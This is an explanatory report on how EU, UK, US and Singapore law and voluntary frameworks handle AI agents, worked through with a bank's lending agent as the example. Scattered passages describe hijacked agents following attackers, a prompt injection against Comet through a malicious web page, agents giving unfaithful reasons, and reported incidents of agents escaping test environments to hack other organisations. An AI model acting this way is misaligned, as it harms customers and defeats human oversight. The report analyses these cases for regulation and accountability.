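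They also give limited protection against hijacked agents. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions could still take out a 12,000-euro loan that the woman does not want, with a valid signature and valid permission. The bank would catch this only if it asked her to confirm.

| Method | What it can prove | What a dishonest or hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to a person | Nothing, though a false or missing notice may break the law | Pose as a human, or name someone it does not act for |
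| Plain identifier | Nothing | Copy another agent's identifier |
| Signed request | The sender has the operator's private key | Sign a harmful request, or use a stolen key |
| A2A Agent Card | Who published the card, if they signed it | Advertise skills it lacks |
| Permission check | The person allowed this kind of action | Cause harm within the permission |

### Do notices work if people ignore them?

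Many people dismiss cookie banners without reading them, and they may come to treat AI notices the same way. The Commission calls this risk "banner blindness" and asks providers to fit notices to the context. It also wants reminders in riskier settings. These two requests are difficult to combine because each extra reminder makes people more used to ignoring notices.

A notice may not help much even if someone reads it. If Air Canada had labeled its chatbot as an AI, the customer looking for a bereavement fare might have been more careful, but he would not have known which part of its answer was wrong.

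These are good reasons not to rely on notices alone, but the bank should still give them. A notice costs the bank almost nothing and may be most useful later. A client who skipped the first line of an email can go back to it when something goes wrong, provided it names the bank and someone to contact. The notice does not excuse a bad decision, and the Commission says explicitly that complying with Article 50 does not make the use of a system lawful.

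### Identifiers and privacy

Identifiers create a more serious problem for people with agents of their own. If the woman's agent used the same identifier with her bank, pharmacy and landlord, the three could combine their records about her. The guidelines might make this worse, because her agent is supposed to disclose whom it acts for. It is unclear whether the agent would have to give her name to every shop it asked for a price, or could say only that it was acting for a private customer.

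Chan and colleagues also worry about privacy and about identifiers and similar measures concentrating power. They call for further study and do not recommend immediate adoption. Under the draft for signed requests, operators publish their own keys, which avoids one form of concentration. But a website may not recognise a small developer's name and may accept only agents from a few large companies.

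On privacy, Loosemore says that a service should not demand more information about the person than it needs. A shop can quote a price without a name, but a bank cannot lend to someone it has not identified. The woman's agent could use a different identifier with each organisation, so that they could not easily match their records. The company that runs the agent could still trace all the identifiers to her if a court ordered it to, although this would leave the company holding a great deal of information. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store proof of an agent's identity and authorisations. This proof might confirm that an adult had approved a purchase of up to 50 euros without revealing who the adult was.

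The bank's own agent needs less privacy because its identifier leads to a company rather than a private person. But its email to a freelancer's client reveals that the freelancer has applied for a loan, and the more clearly the agent explains on whose authority it is writing, the more the client learns. The bank should ask the freelancer before the agent writes to anyone, and let her send a copy of the contract instead.

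## What European Union law requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. Amendments passed in 2026 mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies that outside assessors are qualified to check.

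The lending agent is therefore an AI system like any other. The Act's strictest transparency duties apply to it only if it is "high-risk", a legal category that depends on a system's purpose and hardly at all on its autonomy. Autonomy matters more for the underlying model, because the Commission can consider it when deciding whether a model poses a "systemic risk". Developers of models that do have extra duties.

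### How an agent becomes high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Product law makes it high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex III lists other high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, critical infrastructure and essential services. These uses include sorting emergency calls and evaluating a person's creditworthiness, which the lending agent does.

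The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the Commission's interpretation of these rules. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission published the draft on 19 May, extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

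Under the draft, putting a human in charge does not change the classification. Even if the bank required a loan officer to approve every decision, the agent would still be high-risk because its purpose would be the same.

The Act exempts some systems with a listed use, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. But a system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, so the lending agent does not qualify for the exemption.

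Splitting the agent into parts would not help the vendor either. Under the draft, parts that jointly influence a decision about a person count as one system, and the European Commission explicitly extends this to agentic systems. The software that shortens credit reports would therefore count as part of the agent even if the vendor sold it as a separate AI product, although shortening a document looks like a narrow procedural task. This seems right, since a shortened report caused the 12,000-euro loan to be wrongly refused.

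The draft is less convincing on fraud detection. The Act excludes it from the credit category, and the draft keeps the exclusion even if a credit assessment uses the result. The bank's fraud agent, which wrongly suspected the man with two jobs, could therefore contribute to the bank refusing him credit without counting as high-risk. It is unclear how this fits with the rule on combined systems. The draft also excludes systems used only for "special loans", such as travel loans, but an agent that also handles ordinary loans is high-risk.

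### The duties for the lending agent

If the vendor sells the agent under its own name, which makes it the provider, and the bank is the deployer, the main transparency duties would be as follows.

| Duty | Who has it | What it means here |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Vendor | Describe the agent's design, data, tests and human oversight before selling it |
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Vendor | Build the agent so that it records events by itself throughout its life |
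| Instructions (Article 13) | Vendor | Tell the bank what the agent is for, how accurate it is, where it fails and how to read its logs |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Both | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| Notice (Article 26) | Bank | Tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about them |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Bank | Before first use, identify who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the agent and how people can complain |
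| Registration (Article 49) | Vendor | Enter the agent in an EU database before selling it |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Vendor | Report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Bank | On request, explain the agent's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

Much of this information never reaches the public. The technical documentation is for the authorities, who would normally see it only on request. For credit systems, the vendor checks its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only listed use for which the Act may require an outside assessor. The bank sends the results of its impact assessment to the authority but does not have to publish them. Under the 2026 amendments, the bank can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material.

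The public can read most of the EU database, but a private bank does not have to register its use of the agent. If researchers found a flaw in the agent, the database would identify the vendor and the countries where the agent is on sale, but not the banks that use it.

The logging duty is also quite loose. As Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains, Article 12 states what the logs are for, including identifying risks and monitoring the agent in use, but does not list any fields. The article is better read as requiring the log to record that the credit report was shortened, because the missing page created exactly the kind of risk the logs should help people find, though the vendor could argue otherwise. The Act also does not explicitly require tamper-proof logs, which is a real gap. Help Net Security's contributor, who is developing a tool for signing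 logs, argues that logs have no value as evidence if someone could alter them unnoticed. That overstates the problem, because an auditor could still compare the bank's log with the credit bureau's.

Six months may also be too short for an applicant who discovers the error later. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law requires, so they may have to keep the lending agent's logs for longer.

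A "serious incident" includes serious harm to health or property and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Systematic discrimination against women would qualify, but a single refusal caused by a missing page probably would not. The Commission's guidance on reporting such incidents is still a draft, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

As with Article 50, fines for breaching most of these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving the authorities false information can bring a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the amendments extend this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms. The 15-million-euro fine does not apply to breaches of the impact assessment duty or the right to an explanation, so penalties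 for those depend on national law.

### Which duties apply already

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. A company that follows such standards is presumed to comply with the law.

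Several other parts of the Act already apply:

- Bans on certain harmful practices, such as some kinds of manipulation, since February 2025.
- Duties for developers of general-purpose models, since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.
- The Article 50 duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, since August 2026.
- A duty to support AI literacy among staff, which the amendments made less strict.

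The postponement covers only the first six duties in the table. The other three, on registration, incident reports and explanations, are in other parts of the Act and fall under its general starting date of 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rule that defines those systems is also postponed. These three duties therefore probably have no practical effect yet, although a refused applicant could try to argue otherwise.

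An exception for older systems could matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system is in service before the new date, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The lending agent was already deciding applications in February 2026, so in December 2027 the vendor and the bank might have none of the duties in the table. The vendor could also keep selling the same version to other banks under the exception, because the European Union extended it to later copies of an unchanged design.

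This rule suits a machine that stays the same for ten years better than an agent that changes every month. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt is surely not a significant change, and giving the agent control over customers' credit limits probably is. Replacing the model with a newer version is harder to classify, because the documented design might stay the same while the agent's decisions change. Dated hashes and bills of materials would at least show what changed and when. The exception also gives companies a reason to avoid improving an old agent.

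### Explaining an automated refusal

The GDPR already covers automated decisions, so a refused applicant does not have to wait until 2027. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the applicant explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant state their case, contest the decision and have a human review it.

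Article 15 also entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

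The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

By this standard, the bank would have to do more than send the woman who wanted 12,000 euros the trace of her refusal. A better letter would list the debts the bank had counted and tell her that she would have passed with monthly payments of 875 euros or less, instead of 950. The man with the delivery job might learn that he would have passed with an income of 2,743 euros, instead of the 2,400 the bank had counted. Since he earns 3,200, he would realise that the bank had left out some of his income.

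The word "actually" means that a letter based on an agent's unfaithful explanation would not meet the Court's test, however clear the letter was. The bank therefore needs to check the agent's stated reason before sending the letter.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company withholding information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or the court deciding the dispute, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law may not deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. The bank could therefore withhold its fraud checks from an applicant, but would have to disclose them to the authority or court deciding the dispute.

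Article 22 may not apply if a person makes the final decision, for example when a loan officer refuses a 25,000-euro loan on the agent's advice. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a bank cannot avoid the rules with a token human review. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further by entitling consumers to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

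The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so it may add little for borrowers. It could matter more in hiring, where a recruiter usually makes the final choice and EU law has no equivalent of the credit directive.

### Agents with no fixed purpose

The Act classifies a system by its provider's intended purpose, but many agents are sold for almost any office task. For example, an employee at a small lender might ask such an agent to rank loan applications.

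Under the European Commission's draft, an agent is high-risk if its documentation and advertising present it as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent screening job applicants. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules. The draft would prevent developers from profiting from high-risk uses that they disclaim. But a developer could hardly document an agent's accuracy for every use in Annex III, so most would probably exclude them all.

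If the developer clearly excludes lending, the small lender becomes the provider by changing the agent's purpose. It must write technical documentation for a system it did not build. Normally the original provider must help with documents and technical access, but the amended Article 25 removes that duty if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender would have all the duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them. It would be sensible for the lender not to use the agent for loans, but the employee may not know that.

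### Tools and suppliers

The vendor assesses the lending agent before selling it, but the agent can gain new abilities afterwards. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the vendor did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the bank's staff connected a tool that could change credit limits, the bank might become the provider under the Act.

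The vendor can avoid some repeat assessments by planning for changes, for example by testing the agent with a list of approved read-only tools. This does not work if the agent finds new tools or other agents while running, since nobody can assess them in advance. The Act contains no special rule for this. A cautious provider would limit the agent to tested tools, though the agent would lose some of the flexibility that makes it useful. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on who is responsible after such changes.

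Responsibility is also hard to divide when several companies supply parts of an agent. Article 25 requires the vendor to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service in the agent, specifying the information and technical access the vendor will get. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by the 15-million-euro fine. This strengthens a small vendor's position against a large model developer, although what the developer must provide depends on a vague standard, the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

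Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. If the vendor had built its harness on an open-source program with a nine-page limit, the program's developers would not have to tell the vendor anything. The exemption is reasonable because volunteers could not sign agreements with every user, and the vendor can inspect the code.

Enforcement is also split. A national financial supervisor would normally oversee the bank's use of the agent, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the developer of the general-purpose model. To investigate a bad refusal, the national supervisor might need information that only the AI Office can demand.

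### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI Office is facing its first major test, over incidents in summer 2026 in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Office sent requests for information to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

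On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. If it found a breach, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

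Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

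The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could help the Commission. But the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which suggests that the real-world testing must be deliberate. A hacking exercise that reached the internet by mistake does not fit this definition well. The Commission would have a stronger case for any model that was already on the market at the time, since the exclusion covers only testing done before a model reaches the market.

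A broad exclusion for tests would leave the AI Office with little power over new models when their developers know least about them, while a narrow one could bring ordinary laboratory work under rules written for products. Excluding tests only while they stay inside the laboratory would be a reasonable compromise, but the wording may not support this, and the Court of Justice might have to decide.

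Even under a broad exclusion, the bank would still have other duties if the test copy of its lending agent reached the live loan records. The GDPR would apply as soon as the copy processed a real customer's data.

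## What the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore require

None of these countries has a general AI law like the EU's. The United Kingdom and the United States mostly apply older laws on lending, data protection and consumer rights, which bind a bank whether a person, a formula or an agent makes the decision. Singapore has written a voluntary framework specifically for agents.

If the bank used its lending agent in all three countries, its main disclosures would be these:

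| Country | What the bank discloses | To whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Information about the automated decision and how to contest it | The applicant | Yes |
| United Kingdom | How autonomous the agent is, its risks and the controls on it | The financial regulator | The text is guidance, but the rules behind it are binding |
| United States | The main reasons for a refusal, and which credit bureau supplied a report | The applicant | Yes |
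| Singapore | What the agent may do, which data it can see and whom to contact | The agent's users | No |

### The United Kingdom

An applicant's clearest rights come from data protection law. The UK's version of the GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, lets a company fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it provides safeguards. The bank has to give the applicant information about the decision, and she has much the same rights as in the EU to contest it and have a human review it. It is less certain how much the bank must explain, because the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment came after Brexit, so British courts can consider it but need not follow it.

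The bank remains responsible for personal data even when its AI agent acts autonomously. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commission (still known as the ICO), gave companies this warning in October 2026, as Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*. One of its directors said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Neely (2026) in *AI agents*. The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents, which will help it write guidance and a statutory code. Courts must take such a code into account where relevant, so it would carry more weight than ordinary guidance.

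The bank also answers to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which published its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a bank remains responsible for an agent that a vendor built. The bank should be able to show that it understands how autonomous the agent is, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. The bank could hardly meet that expectation if the vendor refused to say how its harness shortens credit reports.

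The FCA had already announced in June that it would write no new rules for AI, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026). The FCA relies instead on rules that bind every lender. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm and give customers the information they need. Other rules make named senior managers answerable for their areas, including the models used there. The FCA also publishes examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), which it last updated on 1 December. It says agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026).

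Banks should also prepare for customers' agents, which means they need ways to recognise these agents, check what customers have allowed them to do, and help customers if an agent makes a mistake. The FCA also wants firms to consider whether they should accept payments an agent orders, and who would be liable if such a payment went wrong.

The company behind a customer's agent may need the FCA's authorisation if the agent arranges credit or gives financial advice, among other activities. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt the company. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will need it later as they develop. An agent that only explains interest rates could therefore need authorisation after an update that lets it apply for loans.

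Outside finance, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued guidance in March 2026 on how consumer law applies to businesses that use agents. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA expects people to review an agent's performance regularly, including its price information and its handling of refunds and complaints. If the agent breaks the rules, the business should correct it promptly.

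The CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), describes how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for consumers, but does not create new duties. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that launch such agents (DRCF, 2026). They complained that some firms had not approached all the relevant regulators early or openly enough.

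The ICO has so far used data protection law to regulate developers of large models. Neely reports that ten of the largest developers have made or promised changes. The ICO has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly reached external systems, but has not found anyone in breach. None of this requires a developer to tell the bank anything about its model.

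### A refused loan in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A statement that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not enough.

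The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately the factors it considered, and does not let the lender leave out a principal reason. A letter citing an applicant's irregular earnings would therefore break the rule if the agent had refused him because of a branch manager's note.

A notice telling the woman that she had too much debt relative to her income would probably comply, because the agent did consider debts of 950 euros a month. It would comply even though the harness had cut the page that would have changed the result. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy. She would find on page 11 that the bureau had recorded her car loan as repaid. She still would not know why the bank had missed this, but she would have the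 evidence to challenge the refusal.

The notice would be less help to the man with the delivery job. The commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so the bank need not mention in its letter that it had counted only 2,400 of his 3,200 euros. Its definition of income might be unlawful, though, since Regulation B forbids lenders to exclude income because it comes from part-time employment, while allowing them to consider how likely it is to continue. A court would first have to decide whether delivering food through an app is employment.

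Lenders must keep applications, and the recorded information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. The shortened credit report looks like information the bank used, so the bank should probably save it as well as the original. It is less clear whether the rest of the trace counts. According to *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), financial firms still face difficult questions about when an agent's activity becomes a record they must keep.

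### Bank supervisors and Colorado's new law

Guidance on model risk covers what a bank should know about the models it relies on. From 2011, US supervisors advised banks to keep an inventory of their models, document them and have independent staff test them. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider both new and quickly changing. Banks therefore have more specific guidance for a conventional statistical model that scores applicants than for the lending agent, which is harder to understand.

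The bank still has a general duty to manage risk despite the exclusion, and the old advice about inventories and independent testing remains sensible. American agencies also signed the six-agency security guidance on agents, which is advisory too.

Among the US states, Colorado went furthest towards a general AI law. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, including lending, to assess and reduce the risk of discrimination. Colorado postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

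Under the new law, companies will mainly have to tell people that they use automated technology in such decisions. After an unfavourable outcome, they must explain the technology's role in plain language and let people correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The explanation overlaps with the notice lenders already send, but Regulation B gives applicants no right to a human review.

### What American developers of large models must disclose

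Three states have passed laws on companies that develop the most powerful models. The laws do not apply to a bank that rents one.

| Rule | Status | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
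| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

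Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to the accord's deadline for auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are settled.

The bank would learn little about its lending agent from these rules. California's law covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a harness fault that led to thousands of loan refusals would not qualify. Incident reports go to the state rather than to customers such as the bank. The bank can read the published frameworks, but to find out how often the model misreads a credit report, it has to rely on its contract and its own tests.

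### Singapore

Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos in January 2026 and expanded it in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them.

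For the lending agent, the bank would need records of several things:

- **Risks.** The bank should assess how much harm an error could do, whether it could be undone, and how much it can see of an agent that a vendor built.
- **Identity.** Each agent should have a traceable identity that leads to an accountable human, as Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* explains.
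- **Responsibilities.** The bank should define who does what, both among its own staff and between itself and its vendor.
- **Human oversight.** The bank should audit whether approvals still work, for example by tracking how often officers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If they approved nearly every large loan within five seconds, they were probably not reading the files.

The bank should tell users about the agent, whom to contact, and what they themselves are responsible for. Users also need enough training to keep their own core skills, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

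In one of the framework's case studies, IMDA reports that Dayos, a software company, built an agent for its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether the action could be reversed, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer checks a sample of its recorded reasoning every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

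Under this method, the bank would probably not let its agent refuse a loan on its own. A wrongly refused loan can be approved later, but by then the applicant may have lost the car or flat she wanted to buy.

In another case study, the software company Workday tells employees who use its recruiting agent that it is an AI tool, and lets them see its reasoning. Workday is also the defendant in the *Mobley* lawsuit, but the case study is about internal users, so a company could follow its example closely without giving applicants any information.

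### Should agents have their own rules?

Regulation B shows an advantage of relying on existing law. It was written decades before language models, but it requires a bank that refuses an applicant to give the agent's real reasons, because the duty applies to any refusal, whatever technology the bank used. A law written for agents would first have to define them. Experts have not agreed on a definition, and companies might redesign their products to fall outside the one the law adopted.

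Existing law can also apply to companies that run agents in other industries. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) holds companies liable under consumer protection law for what their agents do. The law may be harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose agent. Two years earlier, Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, objected when the agency penalised the maker of a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer for what others might do with its tool.

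*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) makes a different case against new legal rules. Riedl uses the law that governs human agents, such as brokers, to identify problems and then looks for engineering solutions, whereas legal scholars often try to impose that law on software. He argues that ordinary software design already handles several of these problems, arguably better than the law disciplines a human. For example, a credit bureau's server can reject a query about an applicant's ex-husband, whereas the law can only punish a human broker who has already made one. This works where someone has built the right check, but no server would have rejected the woman's shortened credit report.

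The first argument for special rules is that one agent can trigger many laws. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out that a shopping assistant could concern all four British regulators at once. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* concludes that such systems expose gaps that sector-by-sector regulation was not designed to address. An agent can also move from one sector into another. According to Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review*, that FCA study examines whether some AI services that help people with financial decisions are starting to resemble regulated advice.

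Public services are another gap. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) notes that British regulators understandably concentrate on consumers, while no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent that fills in a benefits claim wrongly can do as much harm as one that applies for a bad loan. Loosemore doubts that rules designed for shopping will also suit public services.

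Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require personal agents to act in a "fiduciary-like manner" because they may have access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards (Senator Warner's office, 2026). This roughly means putting the user's interests first, a duty that most existing law lacks. Nair (2026) writes in *Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act* that the bill challenges the FTC's view that existing law is sufficient. The duty would make sense for the woman's own agent, which might otherwise steer her towards whichever lender paid its developer most, but less sense for the bank's lending agent, which openly works for the bank.

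Existing law seems adequate on who is responsible and what an applicant may ask. It is weaker on the evidence needed to answer the applicant's questions, since neither Regulation B nor the Consumer Duty specifies what an agent's log should contain. Regulators could fix this with a narrow rule requiring any lender that uses an agent to save exactly what the model received and keep it for as long as the application itself.

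## What developers disclose today and how it can be checked

Most rules on AI agents are voluntary, not yet in force or vague, so developers still decide most of what they publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) recorded what the public could learn about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Developers disclosed a good deal about what their agents could do but much less about the agents' safety.

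### How the researchers built the Index

The 30 products were chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to use tools to pursue broad goals with limited supervision, and had to be publicly available, usable without programming and suitable for many kinds of task. Each also had to attract wide interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The 30 include 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

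The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, from its price to its known security incidents, for a total of 1,350 entries. Seven experts divided the work by field rather than by product so that they treated all the products alike. A second expert reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They also had GPT-5.2 search the web for possible errors and checked its suggestions by hand. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

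The team relied on documents and demos and did not test the agents. An entry therefore records what a developer disclosed, which may differ from what the product does.

### What developers leave out

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. In the eight safety fields, 135 of 240 entries (56%) are empty, compared with roughly 8% in the other fields. Business platforms have the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, and a company would be most likely to build something like the lending agent on one of these platforms.

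| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| No published safety framework | 10 |
| No documented way to stop the agent | 4 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |

Nine of the agents had published capability test results, but only five had published results from the developer's own safety tests. This difference matters most for agents that act largely on their own. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy on the market, only four had any published safety evaluation, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

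The four agents with system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (the number is given as only two in one passage of the paper). The four with no documented way to stop them are Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. These agents may well have undocumented stop buttons, but a duty manager should not have to search for one during an emergency.

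Some of these figures are probably out of date. The EU's requirement that people be told when they are dealing with an AI took effect seven months after the Index's cutoff, so more developers may now document how they tell them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which announced the Index in February 2026, gives some earlier figures, such as 198 empty entries instead of 227.

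The Index is more useful for finding missing information than for judging the quality of what developers disclose. Claude Code was the only product with an entry in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had an entry in just one. But a filled entry may not be informative. The average one is 14 words long, and Claude Code's entry on internal safety tests refers to a section on agents in the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Claude Code can run on.

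### Three agents and their makers

The researchers looked more closely at one agent of each type. OpenAI built both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent, which works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. The agent operates between L2 and L4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying for an order. OpenAI has published tests of the agent's resistance to misuse, its errors and its fairness, among other things. But people use the same chat window to ask questions and to set off actions on the web, so they may not realise when a request will have real consequences.

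Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, operates at L4 to L5 and doesn't check back with the user after being given a task. The researchers found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injections, but no results for Comet. In 2025, security researchers showed that text on a malicious web page could give the agent commands, and that other attacks could extract data from services connected to it.

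HubSpot Breeze lets businesses create agents by filling in templates. By default, a person has to approve an agent's actions, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without approval. HubSpot hired a security company to try to break into the system, but published neither the method nor the results.

Breeze shows how responsibility for an agent is divided among companies. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and a business chooses the agent's task and permissions. HubSpot can't foresee every task, and the business can't inspect the model. If the agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person, each company can blame a part that another controlled. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance, because no single company is clearly responsible for the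 finished agent.

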